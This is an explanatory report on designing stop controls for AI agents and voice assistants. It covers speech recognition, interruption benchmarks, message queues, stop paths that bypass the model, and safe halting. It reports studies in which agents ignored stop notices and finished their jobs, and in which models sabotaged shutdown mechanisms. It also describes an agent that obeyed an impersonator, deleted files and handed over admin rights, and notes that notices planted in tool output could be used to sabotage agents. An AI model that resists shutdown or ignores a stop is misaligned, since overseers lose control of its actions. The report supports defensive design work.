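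If she faced such a fault only once in ten years, the guard could make her fail to stop it up to half the time before it lost her more hours than it saved. But this calculation assumes every fault leads to two hours of apologies, and some are far worse. It is usually better to reduce accidental presses without making the button harder to use. A designer can leave a gap between the stop and the controls people use most, and keep the stop away from the edge where people grip the phone.

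## Choosing between speech, typed words and a button

A button works only for someone who can reach it. If Dana is washing up and her phone is across the kitchen, she can still shout "stop" without having to remember which screen has the button. But a button press is a single electrical signal, while a shout has to pass through several stages of software before it stops anything.

### From a shout to a command

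Suppose Dana's assistant runs on a smart speaker and is reading out a progress report when she shouts. Four things have to go right:

1. The speaker has to be listening for commands. Many voice assistants ignore everything until they detect a wake word, such as "Alexa", and a startled person may leave it out.
2. It has to pick up her voice over its own. The device can subtract the sound it is playing from the sound its microphones pick up, but loud playback and echoes leave some of it behind.
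3. It has to recognise the word.
4. It has to work out that she is talking to the machine and not to the dog.

If each stage worked 95 times in a hundred, independently of the others, about 81 shouts in a hundred would get through.

A designer could let the device respond to "stop" without a wake word while a job is running. The television or a conversation in the next room would then sometimes stop it by mistake, but this would do little harm if the device only paused and kept the work done so far.

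### Recognising a word said under stress

Speech recognition works well on average, but it can make more errors on the words that matter. Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026), in *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, tested three agents that negotiate freight rates, playing each of them the same recordings of one speaker. The agents got between 1.5% and 6% of all words wrong, but two of them got about 13% of the sums of money wrong. "Stop" is probably easier to recognise than "eighteen thousand five hundred", but a designer can't work out from the error rate for all words how often a system will miss "stop".

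Tests on single commands are more relevant to stopping a machine by voice. Domínguez-Vidal and Sanfeliu (2024), in *Voice Command Recognition for Explicit Intent Elicitation in Collaborative Object Transportation Tasks*, asked ten people whose first language was not English to read out command words, including "stop". Seven small recognition models identified 93.1% to 95.6% of the commands correctly, about two to three percentage points less than on a standard set of test recordings.

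That is roughly one failure in twenty for people reading calmly from a list in a quiet room. Larger models make fewer mistakes, while panic, background noise and speech impairments would tend to cause more. Neither study measured by how much. Trying again may not help if the recogniser failed because of someone's accent or slurred speech, since the cause is still there on the second attempt.

People also change how they speak after a machine mishears them. In Cohn and Zellou's *Prosodic differences in human- and Alexa-directed speech, but similar local intelligibility adjustments*, 53 young Americans read short sentences to a recorded woman and to Alexa's synthetic voice. Both voices were scripted to mishear half of the sentences. When people repeated a misheard sentence, they spoke louder, more slowly and at a higher pitch, equally for the woman and for Alexa.

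They also changed some vowels to make the right word sound less like the wrong one. They could do this only because the voice system's reply had shown what it recognized. Someone who says "stop" and gets no response doesn't have that information.

The changes in the experiment were tiny. People raised their voices by about 0.2 decibels, for example, which nobody would notice. But they were repeating sentences like "The word is bat" in a soundproof booth, and someone watching an agent delete their files would change their voice far more. Cohn and Zellou cite earlier research in which such changes made some recognisers perform worse, so one failed attempt led to another. Some of that research dates from the 1990s and may not apply to current systems, so designers should test theirs on people who are shouting.

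A device that can't make out the words can usually still detect that someone is speaking loudly and repeatedly. If a job is running at the time, that is reason enough to pause it.

### Talking over the machine

Older voice systems ignored anything the user said while the system was talking. A full-duplex system listens while it speaks, so the user can interrupt it.

Many such systems are a chain of separate programs. One turns speech into text, a language model writes the reply and another program reads it out. Meanwhile, a simple detector listens for any human voice. *TASTE2* (2026) describes one such system. When the detector picks up a voice during a reply, the system signals an interruption before it has recognised any words. It then cuts off the speech generator and discards the audio it hasn't played yet. Finally, it resets the signal and reconnects the generator for the next reply,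 but none of these steps halts a tool call.

In other systems, a single model both listens and times its own speech. *An LLM Is All You Need* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that processes the user's audio every 80 milliseconds and each time produces a piece of a word, a pause or a marker that ends its turn. The model can therefore take account of what the user is saying when it chooses whether to keep talking, but it can also choose wrongly.

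A model that listens while it speaks may fail badly when it misses an interruption. *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared two designs. In one, the user's speech and the model's own output entered the language model as one combined stream. When this model failed to stop, it often became incoherent and mixed the user's words into its answer. The other design kept the streams separate, and when it failed to stop, it usually carried on coherently. The study covered only speech, but an agent that also requests tool calls might request the wrong ones when it becomes incoherent.

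Some models prepare their speech in advance. *DiffuPlex* (Kim, 2026) describes one that can predict up to about 1.3 seconds of conversation. If the user then says something unexpected, the model discards whatever it has not yet played. An agent program could discard the emails still in its queue in the same way.

### What the stopwatch measures

Researchers use "latency" for several different delays, and only some of them tell us how quickly a machine stops.

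| Measure | The clock starts when | The clock stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Stop latency in speech benchmarks | The user starts speaking | The system falls silent |
| Response latency in speech benchmarks | The user stops speaking | The system starts speaking again |
| Latency that a voice framework reports about itself | The framework detects that the user has finished | The framework releases the first sound of its reply |
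| Stop latency for an agent that acts | The user starts the stop command | The last unwanted action ends |

The first two definitions come from *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025), a widely used test of how voice systems handle overlapping speech. An earlier version, v1.0, measures how quickly a system replies to an interruption. Kim's model replies in about a third of a second on that version, but this doesn't show when the model stopped talking.

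The reply times can also be misleading. *Decoupling Turn-Taking from Semantics* (2026) points out that the benchmark's measure of ordinary turn-taking counts any reply that begins before the user has finished as a delay of zero. A system that talks over people can therefore have an excellent average reply time.

Delay figures from a voice framework, the software that connects the parts of a voice agent, leave out the time sound spends travelling. Popoca Moran and colleagues measured the delay at the listener's end and found that two frameworks had understated it by 9% and 22%.

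An average stopping time should also be reported with a count of failures, because the average can't include attempts that never stopped the system. *DuplexLedger* (2026) handles this well by keeping an interruption in the record, labelled as a failure, if the assistant is still talking when the time limit runs out.

These papers measure only how long it takes to silence a voice, and not what is in the last row of the table, the one that matters to Dana.

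### Fast stops and false stops

Lin and colleagues played recorded speech to five systems while the systems were talking. In some trials the user interrupted with a new request. In others the user gave a backchannel, the linguists' term for a response like "uh-huh" that shows the listener is following and invites the speaker to continue. In still others the user spoke to someone else, or a stranger talked in the background. The table adds two models from 2026 that other researchers ran on the same benchmark.

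| System | Time to fall silent when interrupted | Answers the interruption | Carries on regardless | Carries on after "uh-huh" | Answers background speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 0.23 s | 78% | 10% | 70% | 93% |
| Moshi | 1.16 s | 50% | 26% | 6% | 21% |
| Freeze-Omni | 1.42 s | 72% | 12% | 80% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Live | 2.20 s | 33% | 55% | 93% | 70% |
| Nova Sonic | 2.25 s | 24% | 71% | 98% | 1% |
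| Lu and colleagues' combined-stream model | 0.74 s | 72% | 17% | 96% | Not reported |
| Chen and colleagues' model | 0.75 s | 42% | 10% | 24% | 6% |

Of the five older systems, GPT-4o Realtime was the quickest to stop, but also the most likely to stop when it shouldn't. It fell silent within a quarter of a second for nearly anything, including a stranger's voice. Nova Sonic almost never stopped for a stranger's voice, but it also kept talking through most real interruptions. These versions date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are mainly useful for showing the trade-off between stopping for the user and ignoring other sounds.

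The trade-off can be avoided. Lu and colleagues trained their model to produce an explicit marker when the user interrupted. It stopped in about three quarters of a second and still carried on after 96% of backchannels. Without the marker, it took 1.90 seconds to stop. Chen and colleagues' model stopped as fast as Lu's did with the marker, but after most backchannels it neither answered nor picked up where it had left off.

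A system with a short stop latency may only pause and then keep talking. Gemini carried on after 93% of backchannels, yet its average stop latency for them was 0.66 seconds, so in many of those cases it must have paused briefly and continued. Someone who heard that pause after saying "stop" might think the command had worked.

How often a model processes new audio also affects its speed. *D2* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) varied this interval from 80 to 1,040 milliseconds. The model responded to an interruption in 0.40 seconds at the shortest interval and 1.30 seconds at the longest. But at the shortest interval it stayed silent through only 21% of the user's pauses, compared with 62% at the longest. A person who says "Stop... no, wait... stop the messages" needs a system that reacts at the first word and then keeps quiet.

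How quickly a model stops talking when interrupted also depends on the kind of conversation, though the effect differs between models. *M3-DuplexBench* (Fukuda, Ando and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of real conversations and synthetic ones. With the real recordings, six freely available English-language models took between 1.0 and 2.1 seconds on average to fall silent, and two Japanese models took 2.4 and 2.7 seconds. Most of the English models stopped sooner with the real recordings than with the synthetic ones (Moshi took 1.0 seconds rather than 2.3), but PersonaPlex and both Japanese models were slower. In the real conversations, PersonaPlex talked for about twice as long through a backchannel as through an interruption, while BayLing-Duplex talked for about as long through either.

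Fukuda and colleagues classify any stretch of speech lasting 0.8 seconds or less as a backchannel, and they give better scores to models that keep talking through it. A sharp "stop!" is usually shorter than that, so a model could earn a good score for ignoring it. In the other benchmarks, the interruptions are mainly new questions and requests, and a bare "stop" might be easier or harder for a model to catch. The published scores therefore don't show how well a model responds to "stop", and a developer would need to test the word itself.

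### When the delay is in the network

The most capable voice models run in data centres, so the user's voice has to travel there and the reply has to travel back. Popoca Moran and colleagues estimated that this round trip took nearly 1.4 seconds for GPT-Live, an OpenAI model that takes in and produces speech directly.

*InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a delay of about 1.5 seconds for GPT-Live. The model scored 86% on conversational timing with the delay and 56% without it. The delay presumably made the model seem more patient, because replies that began too early were heard only after the user's pause had ended. The benchmark's interruption test checks only that what the system says next addresses the new request, and sets no limit on how long the system may keep talking.

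A delay that makes conversation more polite also makes a machine slower to stop. Designers can avoid most of this delay by having the device in Dana's kitchen detect the word "stop" itself. The device can then go silent at once and send the halt directly to the agent program, without waiting for the voice model.

### When "ok" counts as a yes

Popoca Moran and colleagues also tested what happens when someone murmurs agreement while an agent is talking. Two of their agents ran on the frameworks Pipecat and LiveKit Agents with the default settings, under which the agent stops talking after 0.2 seconds of detected speech in Pipecat and 0.5 seconds in LiveKit, whatever the words are. Both agents stopped at almost every murmur of agreement.

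The agents often took the murmur for an answer, which is worse than the nuisance of stopping too readily. In 3 of 15 calls with Pipecat and 2 of 15 with LiveKit, the caller said "ok" over the agent and the agent recorded a deal. GPT-Live never did this. The numbers are small and the "caller" was a set of recordings, but the mistake is serious because it treats someone trying to get a word in as having agreed to a price.

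When a user talks over an agent, their words should be able to stop it but never to approve anything. If Dana says "OK, OK, stop" while her assistant is asking whether to continue, the assistant must not take "OK, OK" as permission.

### What people mean by "stop"

Even a correctly recognised "stop" can mean several things. *Making Sense of Stop* (2021) examines 132 uses of the word by people directing a small wheeled robot around an unfamiliar building. They could see a map and ask for photographs. They believed the robot understood them by itself, but one hidden experimenter interpreted their instructions and another drove it.

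The uses fall into four groups by timing:

- 71 came while the robot was carrying out an instruction;
- 38 were part of the instruction itself, as in "Move forward to end of hallway, stop at wall";
- 9 came while the operator and the robot were still clarifying the instruction, as when the robot asked how far to go and the operator answered "until I tell you to stop";
- 14 came after the robot had finished.

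Timing therefore resolves much of the ambiguity. When people said "stop" while the robot was moving, they meant it should halt now, but when they said it before the robot set off, they were usually describing where or when it should halt later.

In 59 of the 71 cases in the first group, there was no sign that anything had gone wrong. The operator had often spotted something interesting on the map and wanted a closer look. In the other 12, the operator seemed to be stopping the robot to correct it. The researchers warn that these counts are rough because they had to infer people's intentions from what they said next. Still, an agent that responded to every "stop" by apologizing and asking what it did wrong would often do so when the operator had no complaint.

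The paper also notes that "stop" can mean "wait", as on a stop sign, "end this for good", or "don't do this again", as in "stop interrupting me". If Dana says "stop emailing my clients", she might mean this job or every future one. Either way she wants the emails to stop, so the agent can pause first and then ask whether she meant future jobs too.

Timing is a weaker guide for agents than for robots. The robot did one thing at a time, but Dana's assistant might be sending messages in the background while she dictates a note asking a taxi driver to stop at the side entrance.

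### Other words for the same thing

People don't always say "stop". Summer Yue's first order to her agent was "Do not do that", and Nikos tried "shut up" at his New Year's party. The example of a typical interruption in Lin's benchmark starts with "Wait".

A recogniser with a short list of commands will miss many of these. The one Domínguez-Vidal and Sanfeliu used to direct a robot recognises eight words: "down", "go", "left", "no", "right", "stop", "up" and "yes". If someone shouts "wait", the recogniser must either match it to one of those eight or reject it. The list includes both "no" and "go", which differ by one consonant and could have opposite effects.

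A rule that the US Federal Communications Commission adopted in 2024 requires companies that send automated texts to accept any of seven replies as a request to stop: "stop", "quit", "end", "revoke", "opt out", "cancel" or "unsubscribe". Companies must also honor any other wording that a reasonable person would understand as a request to stop. The rule gives them up to ten business days to act, which is too long to wait for an agent to stop, so an agent's designer should copy only the vocabulary.

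The same two-part approach would suit a typed stop command. An ordinary program checks each incoming message against a list of words in every language the user is likely to write in. If it finds a match, it halts the agent without needing the language model to read the message. Otherwise, it pauses the agent until the message has been interpreted.

A spoken list should be shorter, because the recogniser can confuse each extra word with ordinary speech. "End", for instance, sounds much like "and". "Stop", "wait", "cancel" and "no" would be a reasonable set to test, with "no" causing only a pause.

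### "Tell him to stop"

A program that halts whenever it finds the word "stop" will also halt when a user dictates "Tell Mum to stop worrying". For typed messages, the program can instead check whether the message contains only a stop word, perhaps with "please", the agent's name or exclamation marks. Such a message, like "STOP OPENCLAW", is almost certainly a command.

Longer sentences are harder to interpret. "Tell him to stop" asks the agent to pass on a message, while "I told you to stop" demands that it halt. A language model can usually tell them apart, but the agent should pause while it does so. Under the figures assumed earlier, pausing is worthwhile if there is more than a 0.4% chance that Dana meant the agent, so the program can pause for almost any sentence that contains a stop word.

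Deciding when to resume is harder. The model doing the job can't be relied on to decide, since it may be the one that has gone wrong. A separate model could check the sentence and resume the job if Dana was clearly dictating. If there is any doubt, the screen can show "Paused. Did you mean me?" and wait for her to tap.

With speech, people who aren't using the assistant can also stop it, sometimes by accident. A child in the same room may yell "Stop it!" at her brother. If the machine obeyed only Dana's voice, it would avoid this false stop, but the child couldn't stop it when it was about to hurt someone. For a robot, a needless halt is clearly better than a failure to stop. If an assistant halts needlessly while sending emails, Dana can resume with a tap.

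### Why people would rather talk

Domínguez-Vidal and Sanfeliu compared voice and buttons directly by having 23 people carry an aluminium bar through a maze with a humanoid robot. At each junction, the person had to tell the robot which way to go. Everyone tried three methods: pushing or pulling on the bar, pressing one of three buttons on its handle, and saying "go", "left" or "right".

The buttons worked without noticeable delay and always sent the right command. The voice system was slower and sometimes failed, partly because of a wireless microphone and the noise of the robot's wheels. Even so, 20 of the 23 people thought the voice system suited the task better. They also rated it higher for comfort and for trust in the robot.

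These people were choosing a route, so a misunderstood "left" did little harm. They might have felt differently if the robot had been pushing them against a wall. The study also reports people's preferences, not how quickly or reliably they got the robot to do what they wanted, so it doesn't support replacing a stop button with voice commands.

NASA's engineers found that drivers in an emergency go back to the procedure they have practised most. Someone who directs a robot by voice all day will therefore very likely shout at it when it goes wrong, even with a red button in front of them, which is a good reason to make spoken stops work.

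### Matching the control to the machine

The times in this table are rough estimates for someone who has already decided to stop the machine.

| Method | Speed | Reach | Likely failure | Who it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | One to three seconds | Across a room, with full hands | The machine misses the word or responds to someone else's | People who can't speak or whose speech the recogniser handles badly, and anyone who has to stay quiet |
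| Typed text | Five seconds or more | Anywhere the user can open the right conversation | The message waits unread or uses an unexpected word | People who can't type or read easily, and anyone whose hands are busy |
| On-screen button | Under half a second if the button is visible, far longer if it isn't | Anywhere the user has a connected screen | The button is on another screen or the connection drops | People who can't see or touch the screen, unless the button works with their assistive software |
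| Physical control | Under half a second within arm's reach | Arm's length, unless there is a remote control | The person doesn't know about it or has to approach a dangerous machine | People who can't reach it or press hard enough |

Each method in the table excludes different people, so offering two together can serve many people whom one alone would exclude. The best pair depends on the machine.

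The first way to stop a smart speaker should be speech, because people use it from across the room and already talk to it. It should respond to "stop" on its own while a job is running, and detect the word on the device itself. The second way should be a large button on top that halts every job the assistant has started, wherever that job is running. People who can't speak clearly need the button, and so does anyone whose spoken "stop" didn't work. The button has to be separate from the one that turns off the microphones.

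For an assistant on a phone, like Dana's, the main control should be a button on the lock screen. It is quick and silent, and it doesn't depend on the phone recognizing words. Typed stop words should work as well, since people who give orders in a chat will object there too. Speech is a useful third method when the phone is out of reach, but a phone in a bag may not pick up what someone says.

An agent that makes phone calls also has to work for the person it calls, who sees no screen and never agreed to use it. That person can speak, press a key on the phone or hang up. The agent could say at the start that pressing the star key will stop it, which would give the person something close to a button. Hanging up should halt any action the agent has begun because of the call, since a person who hangs up in alarm will assume that nothing more will happen.

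A robot needs a physical stop on its body and another at a distance, and speech should supplement both. Speech helps people who have stepped back out of reach, as most of the participants in Morales's grocery experiment did, and it lets a bystander stop the robot without knowing where the button is. But motors are noisy and frightened people may be unable to speak, so speech alone can't meet ISO's requirement that an emergency stop be available at all times.

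All of a machine's stop methods should trigger the same halt, and none should undo another. Someone frightened enough to shout "stop" will probably hit the button as well, and that press must not restart the job.

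## Making the agent halt quickly and safely

Dana's stop command, whether shouted, typed or tapped, can go to the language model as a message or straight to the program that runs the tool calls. Typed commands often take the first route, which is slower and less reliable.

### A typed stop waits its turn

OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, part of the agent's documentation, describes what happens by default to an ordinary message that arrives during a job. Suppose a user types "leave the invoices alone" while the agent is deleting files:

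1. The program puts the message in a queue.
2. The tool call that is already running continues to the end, even if that takes more than two minutes.
3. If the model has requested several calls to run one after another, the program skips those that haven't started. If it has requested them all at once, they all finish.
4. The program adds the user's message to the conversation, after the results of the tool calls, and sends everything to the model.
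5. The model generates its next step, which may or may not take the message into account.

Some settings make the message wait even longer. OpenClaw's *Command queue* lists four modes, and in two of them ordinary messages wait until the whole job is over. Replit's *message queue* also holds messages until the company's coding agent finishes its job, unless the user moves one forward, but a separate Stop button interrupts the work. A queue suits someone who wants to add a request without disturbing the current one, but a stop command should not wait in it.

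According to OpenClaw, 20 English phrases skip the queue and abort the task if the user sends one as a message by itself. They include "do not do that", "stop don't do anything" and "stop openclaw", which are very close to the orders that Summer Yue typed without effect, so her messages should now work. "Wait, not those ones" isn't among the 20 and would presumably still join the queue.

### Whether the model obeys

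A model that receives a stop command may still carry on. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, gave agents a routine server health check. They had to report disk space, memory, load and the busiest programs, which took about four commands. After the first or second command, a notice told the agent to stop, issue no further commands and return control to its operator. The notice appeared at the end of the command's output in half of the trials and as a message in the conversation in the other half.

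The agents ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, and none stopped in any of the 40 trials. On average they ran about 2.5 more commands, which was roughly the rest of the job. When the notice was in the command output, they never mentioned it. When it came as a message, they acknowledged it in all 20 trials, but only after finishing the work.

When Munirathinam repeated the version with the notice in the output, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials, while GPT-4o mini again never stopped. On a different, simulated task, six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-4.1, stopped in 28 of 120 trials, and Gemini accounted for 20 of the 28.

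A model can have good reason to ignore a notice in command output. If it obeyed such notices, anyone who can edit a file or web page it reads could sabotage it by planting one. A message in the conversation is closer to what Dana would type, but Munirathinam tested that version only on the two GPT-4o models. The agents also had only a few harmless commands left, and an agent that finishes a health check is less worrying than one that finishes emptying an inbox. The study shows that asking a model to stop is unreliable, but it doesn't establish how often a current model would ignore its own user.

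Tests of newer models don't settle this either. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 agents, some on 2026 models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, through simulated jobs while another model pressed them to misbehave. Judges rated 47.1% of the runs unsafe. Responding badly to an interruption was only one of many failures they counted, so the figure doesn't show how often agents ignored a stop.

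Perez describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, in which some sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. The worst did so in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Most models became more likely to resist when that instruction was moved into the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing orders. Perez contrasts this artificial scenario with a set of realistic, harmless situations in which the rate of resistance was about 16%, which is still far too high for an emergency control.

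### When the user changes the request

People often interrupt an agent to correct it and want the work to continue afterwards. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 165 tasks on websites such as a shop, a forum and a map. The researchers changed the request with an addition that supplied a missing detail, a revision that corrected a mistake, or a retraction that withdrew a requirement. To time each change, they first ran the original request and then interrupted 60% of the way through that run.

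The agents ran on six models: Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 4.5, Qwen3, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Large 3. After an addition, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55% of the tasks within 30 further actions, and Mistral Large 3 about 23%. Most successes came within the first ten of those actions.

Agents often failed because they kept working from the old request. In one task, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the trip should start from Randyland. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the map's "From" box and reported times for the wrong journey. In the successful run, it changed the starting point and recalculated the route before answering.

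The success rates don't show how much harm the interruptions did. Zou and colleagues compared the interrupted agents with agents that received only the original request, which was incomplete or mistaken. They didn't compare them with agents that received the full request from the start, so some of the failures may reflect difficult tasks rather than the interruptions.

The map error would be more serious in an agent that sends messages. If Dana types "only my sisters", her assistant could reply "Of course" while the recipient list still contains 200 clients. So when a correction pauses the job, the program should also discard any tool calls the model requested under the old instructions. The assistant can then show the new recipient list before it continues.

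Resuming after a pause is also unreliable if it depends on the model keeping track of where it stopped. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) instructed five current voice agents to carry on after interruptions, then interrupted them while they were reporting results. On average they resumed 74% of the time after a pause but only 49% of the time after the user had asked a question. Gemini resumed after 90% of pauses, but left out some of the information 43% of the time. An agent program can avoid such gaps by keeping its own list of finished and unfinished actions. Without that list, a pause meant to delay Dana by half a minute could result in some people getting no message and others getting two.

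### A stop that bypasses the model

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises developers to build stop mechanisms that work outside the agent's reasoning. Munirathinam tested a simple one on the simulated task. An ordinary program checked each tool result for a halt notice and, when it found one, ended the loop before the model could take another turn. It stopped the agents in all 120 trials, with no further tool calls. When the same models were only asked to stop, they made 195 further calls in 120 trials. Munirathinam points out that the perfect score follows from the design, since stopping did not depend on the model.

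For a real agent, a separate stop path has to do more than end the loop:

1. It cancels any messages waiting in the queue, so that none of them starts new work. OpenClaw does this before it aborts the current job.
2. It blocks new tool calls and new requests to the model.
3. It ends the tool calls that are running, along with any other programs they have started.
4. It withdraws any question that is waiting for the user's approval. Otherwise, a late tap on "Allow" could set off another action.
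5. It stops any helper agents, which are agents that the main one has started to share the work.
6. For a full stop, it also withdraws the agent's access to the user's accounts.

Developers can implement the second step with a flag, a stored yes-or-no value that the stop button changes. *Orchestral AI* (2026) describes a framework that checks such a flag as it works through tool calls. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, warns that a call can still run after the user presses stop if the program checks the flag only once per round, and says that checking before every tool call and every request to the model prevents this.

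The third step is easy to get wrong. Joshi tested it on Crewroom, a desktop agent program he had built. In each of three tests, he pressed Ctrl-C, the usual way to end a command, while the agent was running a command that took 30 seconds. Crewroom immediately recorded the command as "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end and had its full effect. Similarly, when OpenClaw's agent is waiting for a background command, interrupting the tool call may end only the wait and leave the command running.

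An agent program can also resume a job that the user stopped. Joshi lists the case of a program designed to pick up unfinished work after a crash. If it can't distinguish a crash from a deliberate stop, it may restart the stopped job. The program therefore needs to record that a person ended the job and keep that record when it restarts.

Helper agents make a partial stop more likely. If Dana's assistant has given 50 names to each of four helpers, stopping the assistant alone leaves four programs sending messages. In OpenClaw, an explicit stop also cancels the helpers and any helpers they have started. Another method is to give each helper a digital key derived from the main agent's key. *Law at the Speed of AI* explains that revoking the main agent's key then invalidates all the helpers' keys. This works only if the services recheck the keys before each action.

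Cutting off a single tool is not enough to stop an agent. Perez notes that the agent's program may retry, switch to another tool or find another channel. For example, an assistant that loses access to the mail server might start sending text messages.

A stop command should also do nothing except stop the agent. Perez describes an agent that took orders from a stranger who had copied its owner's display name. The agent shut down as instructed, but also deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights.

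The two routes have different effects on work that has already begun:

| State of the action | Typed message that the model reads | Separate stop path |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet requested | Happens unless the model changes its plan | Never starts |
| Requested but not started | May be skipped, depending on how the program runs its calls | Never starts |
| Running on the agent's computer | Usually runs to the end | Ends, if the program also ends everything the call has started |
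| Handed to a helper agent | Continues unless the model tells the helper to stop | Ends, if the stop covers helpers |
| Accepted by another service | Goes ahead | Goes ahead, unless that service can cancel it |

The last row is a limit on every stop, because many services offer no way to cancel a request that they have accepted.

### Which delay matters most

A simple formula shows what each delay costs:

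harm = rate of action × (time to notice + time to decide + time to act + time to halt)

Suppose an agent is deleting two emails a second. Its user takes 20 seconds to notice, three to decide and two to press the button, and the agent then takes 30 seconds to halt. The user loses 110 emails in those 55 seconds. The table shows what happens if the developer shortens the halt to one second, or helps the user notice in five seconds.

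| Notice | Decide and act | Halt | Total | Emails deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 5 s | 30 s | 55 s | 110 |
| 20 s | 5 s | 1 s | 26 s | 52 |
| 5 s | 5 s | 30 s | 40 s | 80 |
| 5 s | 5 s | 1 s | 11 s | 22 |

The faster halt saves 58 emails and the earlier notice saves 30. A developer whose agent takes half a minute to halt should fix that first, especially since that improvement doesn't depend on how alert the user is. After that, noticing the problem takes 20 of the remaining 26 seconds, so a clearer display would save far more emails than an even faster halt. Cutting the halt from one second to half a second would save only one email.

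Reliability can matter more than either. Suppose the inbox holds 2,000 emails and the one-second stop fails one time in twenty, in which case the agent deletes everything. The average loss is then 0.95 × 52 + 0.05 × 2,000, or about 149 emails, compared with 110 for a 30-second halt that always works. The fast stop is better here only if it fails less than about 3% of the time. A stop command that works only if the model follows it is unlikely to be that reliable with every model.

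The formula assumes that the agent works at a steady pace and that every action does equal harm, so it doesn't fit an agent that can delete the whole inbox with one command. It still measures the benefit of slowing a steady agent down. If the agent deleted one email every two seconds instead of two a second, every figure in the last column would fall by three quarters.

### Halting in the middle of a step

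The fastest halt isn't always the safest. Perez gives the example of a chemical plant, where the running process keeps heat and pressure under control. An abrupt shutdown can cause the release that operators want to prevent, so they shut the plant down in a fixed order. An escalator may also have two ways to stop. A "glide stop" is used for ordinary halts and brings it to rest gradually, within about 1.5 metres, while the emergency button stops it at once and can injure riders.

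For an agent, a safe halt means that nothing more will happen and that someone can work out what has already happened. An abrupt stop can fail this test. Suppose an agent has to pay Dana's rent and then mark it as paid in her spreadsheet. If the stop takes effect between the two steps, the money has gone but the spreadsheet shows the rent as unpaid, so the agent may pay again the next time it runs.

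The agent program can guard against this by writing "about to pay the rent" in a log before it contacts the bank. If that entry later has no result recorded, the payment may have gone through. Joshi recommends telling the model in such cases, "outcome unknown, check before repeating". The agent can then look at the bank account before doing anything else. Many payment services also accept a unique reference with each request and ignore a second request with the same reference.

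Such a log is more likely to be complete if the user stops the program than if they unplug the machine. Crewroom hands each log entry to the operating system, which keeps it even if the program stops abruptly, but a power cut can still destroy an entry that hasn't reached the disk. A program can force each entry onto the disk before continuing, though this slows it down somewhat.

In the rent example, it's better for the agent to finish updating the spreadsheet before it halts, because the update takes a fraction of a second, moves no more money and leaves an accurate record. Munirathinam's proposed standard for halt notices makes the same exception, allowing an agent to complete "only the minimal step needed to leave a safe state". The exception doesn't cover the rest of the job, so if the agent had five more bills to pay, it should leave them all unpaid.

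A two-legged robot also needs a moment before it loses power, because it stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints. If a stop cuts the power in mid-stride, the robot may fall on the person who pressed the button. It should put its foot down, settle into a stable position and then cut the power, which is a category 1 stop. But if its arm is pressing someone against a wall, the arm has to release them immediately while the legs keep the robot balanced. One stop command may therefore need to do different things to different parts of a machine.

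Whether the program should finish the current step or cut it off depends on what the rest of the step would do. If the rest would add to the harm, as when an agent is deleting files, the program should cut it off. If it would only tidy up, and takes no more than a second or two, the program should let it finish. Longer waits soon add to the harm. In the email example, the user would lose another 20 emails in ten seconds.

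Developers should make this choice for each tool in advance rather than leave it to the model during an emergency, because the model may treat the whole job as something to finish, as the GPT-4o agents did. OpenClaw already distinguishes between tools to some extent. When a user wants a correction to take effect immediately, it offers to interrupt the running tool only if that tool can stop safely, and otherwise explains the wait. An emergency stop also needs a time limit. If a step hasn't finished after, say, two seconds, the program should cut it off and log the outcome as unknown.

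Steps that can be safely interrupted at any moment are better still. A program editing a document can write the new version to a separate file and replace the old one only when the new one is complete. A database can group several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If Dana's assistant sends one message per call, a halt never has to wait for more than one message, and the log shows exactly who has received one.

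## Showing that the stop was received

A user who presses stop can't see the program that is supposed to halt, so until a signal arrives, they can't tell whether the stop is working or has failed.

### When nothing seems to happen

Pedestrians also often don't know whether a crossing button has registered their press or works at all, according to the US Federal Highway Administration's *An Evaluation of Illuminated Pedestrian Push Buttons in Windsor, Ontario*. If the walk signal doesn't come soon, they may decide the button is broken and cross early. At two busy junctions in Miami Beach, new buttons responded to each press with a visual signal and a sound. More people then pressed the button, and more of those who pressed it waited for the walk signal. The buttons gave both responses together, so a light alone might have less effect.

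Users of AI programs also press again or try something else. In *Can't stop ai bot streaming*, a user of the forum software Discourse describes a chatbot that had been producing text for over an hour. Each click on the pause button halted the text for about a second before it continued, so the acknowledgement was misleading. A developer confirmed the bug, and the user finally ended the stream by restarting the software.

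Users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, have reported similar trouble. In *Agent ignoring stop button and calls to stop in the chat*, one user typed several requests to stop and then pressed both the stop and cancel buttons. McAlister, in *Can't stop agent*, tried archiving the agent instead, but it disappeared and came back with an error message. The user in *Stopped Chats Continue to Use Tokens and Try to Access Resources* clicked stop, closed the chat and then saw the usage figures keep rising. Like the drivers' complaints about runaway cars, these reports show what people try when a stop fails, but they don't show how often that happens.

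Repeated presses are risky when the same button also resumes the job. Suppose Dana taps such a button every half second until her phone shows "Paused". If that takes 1.4 seconds, she has tapped three times and the assistant ends up paused. If it takes 1.6 seconds, she has tapped four times, and the last tap sets the assistant running again as she puts the phone away. The button should send "pause" rather than "switch to the other state", so that extra presses change nothing.

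According to GitHub, the first press of Escape in Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, only shows a reminder to press again. The second press cancels the work only if it comes within half a second, so someone who stops to read the reminder will probably be too late. Ctrl+C stops the agent with one press if no requests are waiting. Otherwise, each press first removes one waiting request, so with three in the queue, the agent stops on the fourth press. If the queue is empty, a quick second press closes the whole session, including the screen that showed what the agent was doing.

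### How soon the signal should come
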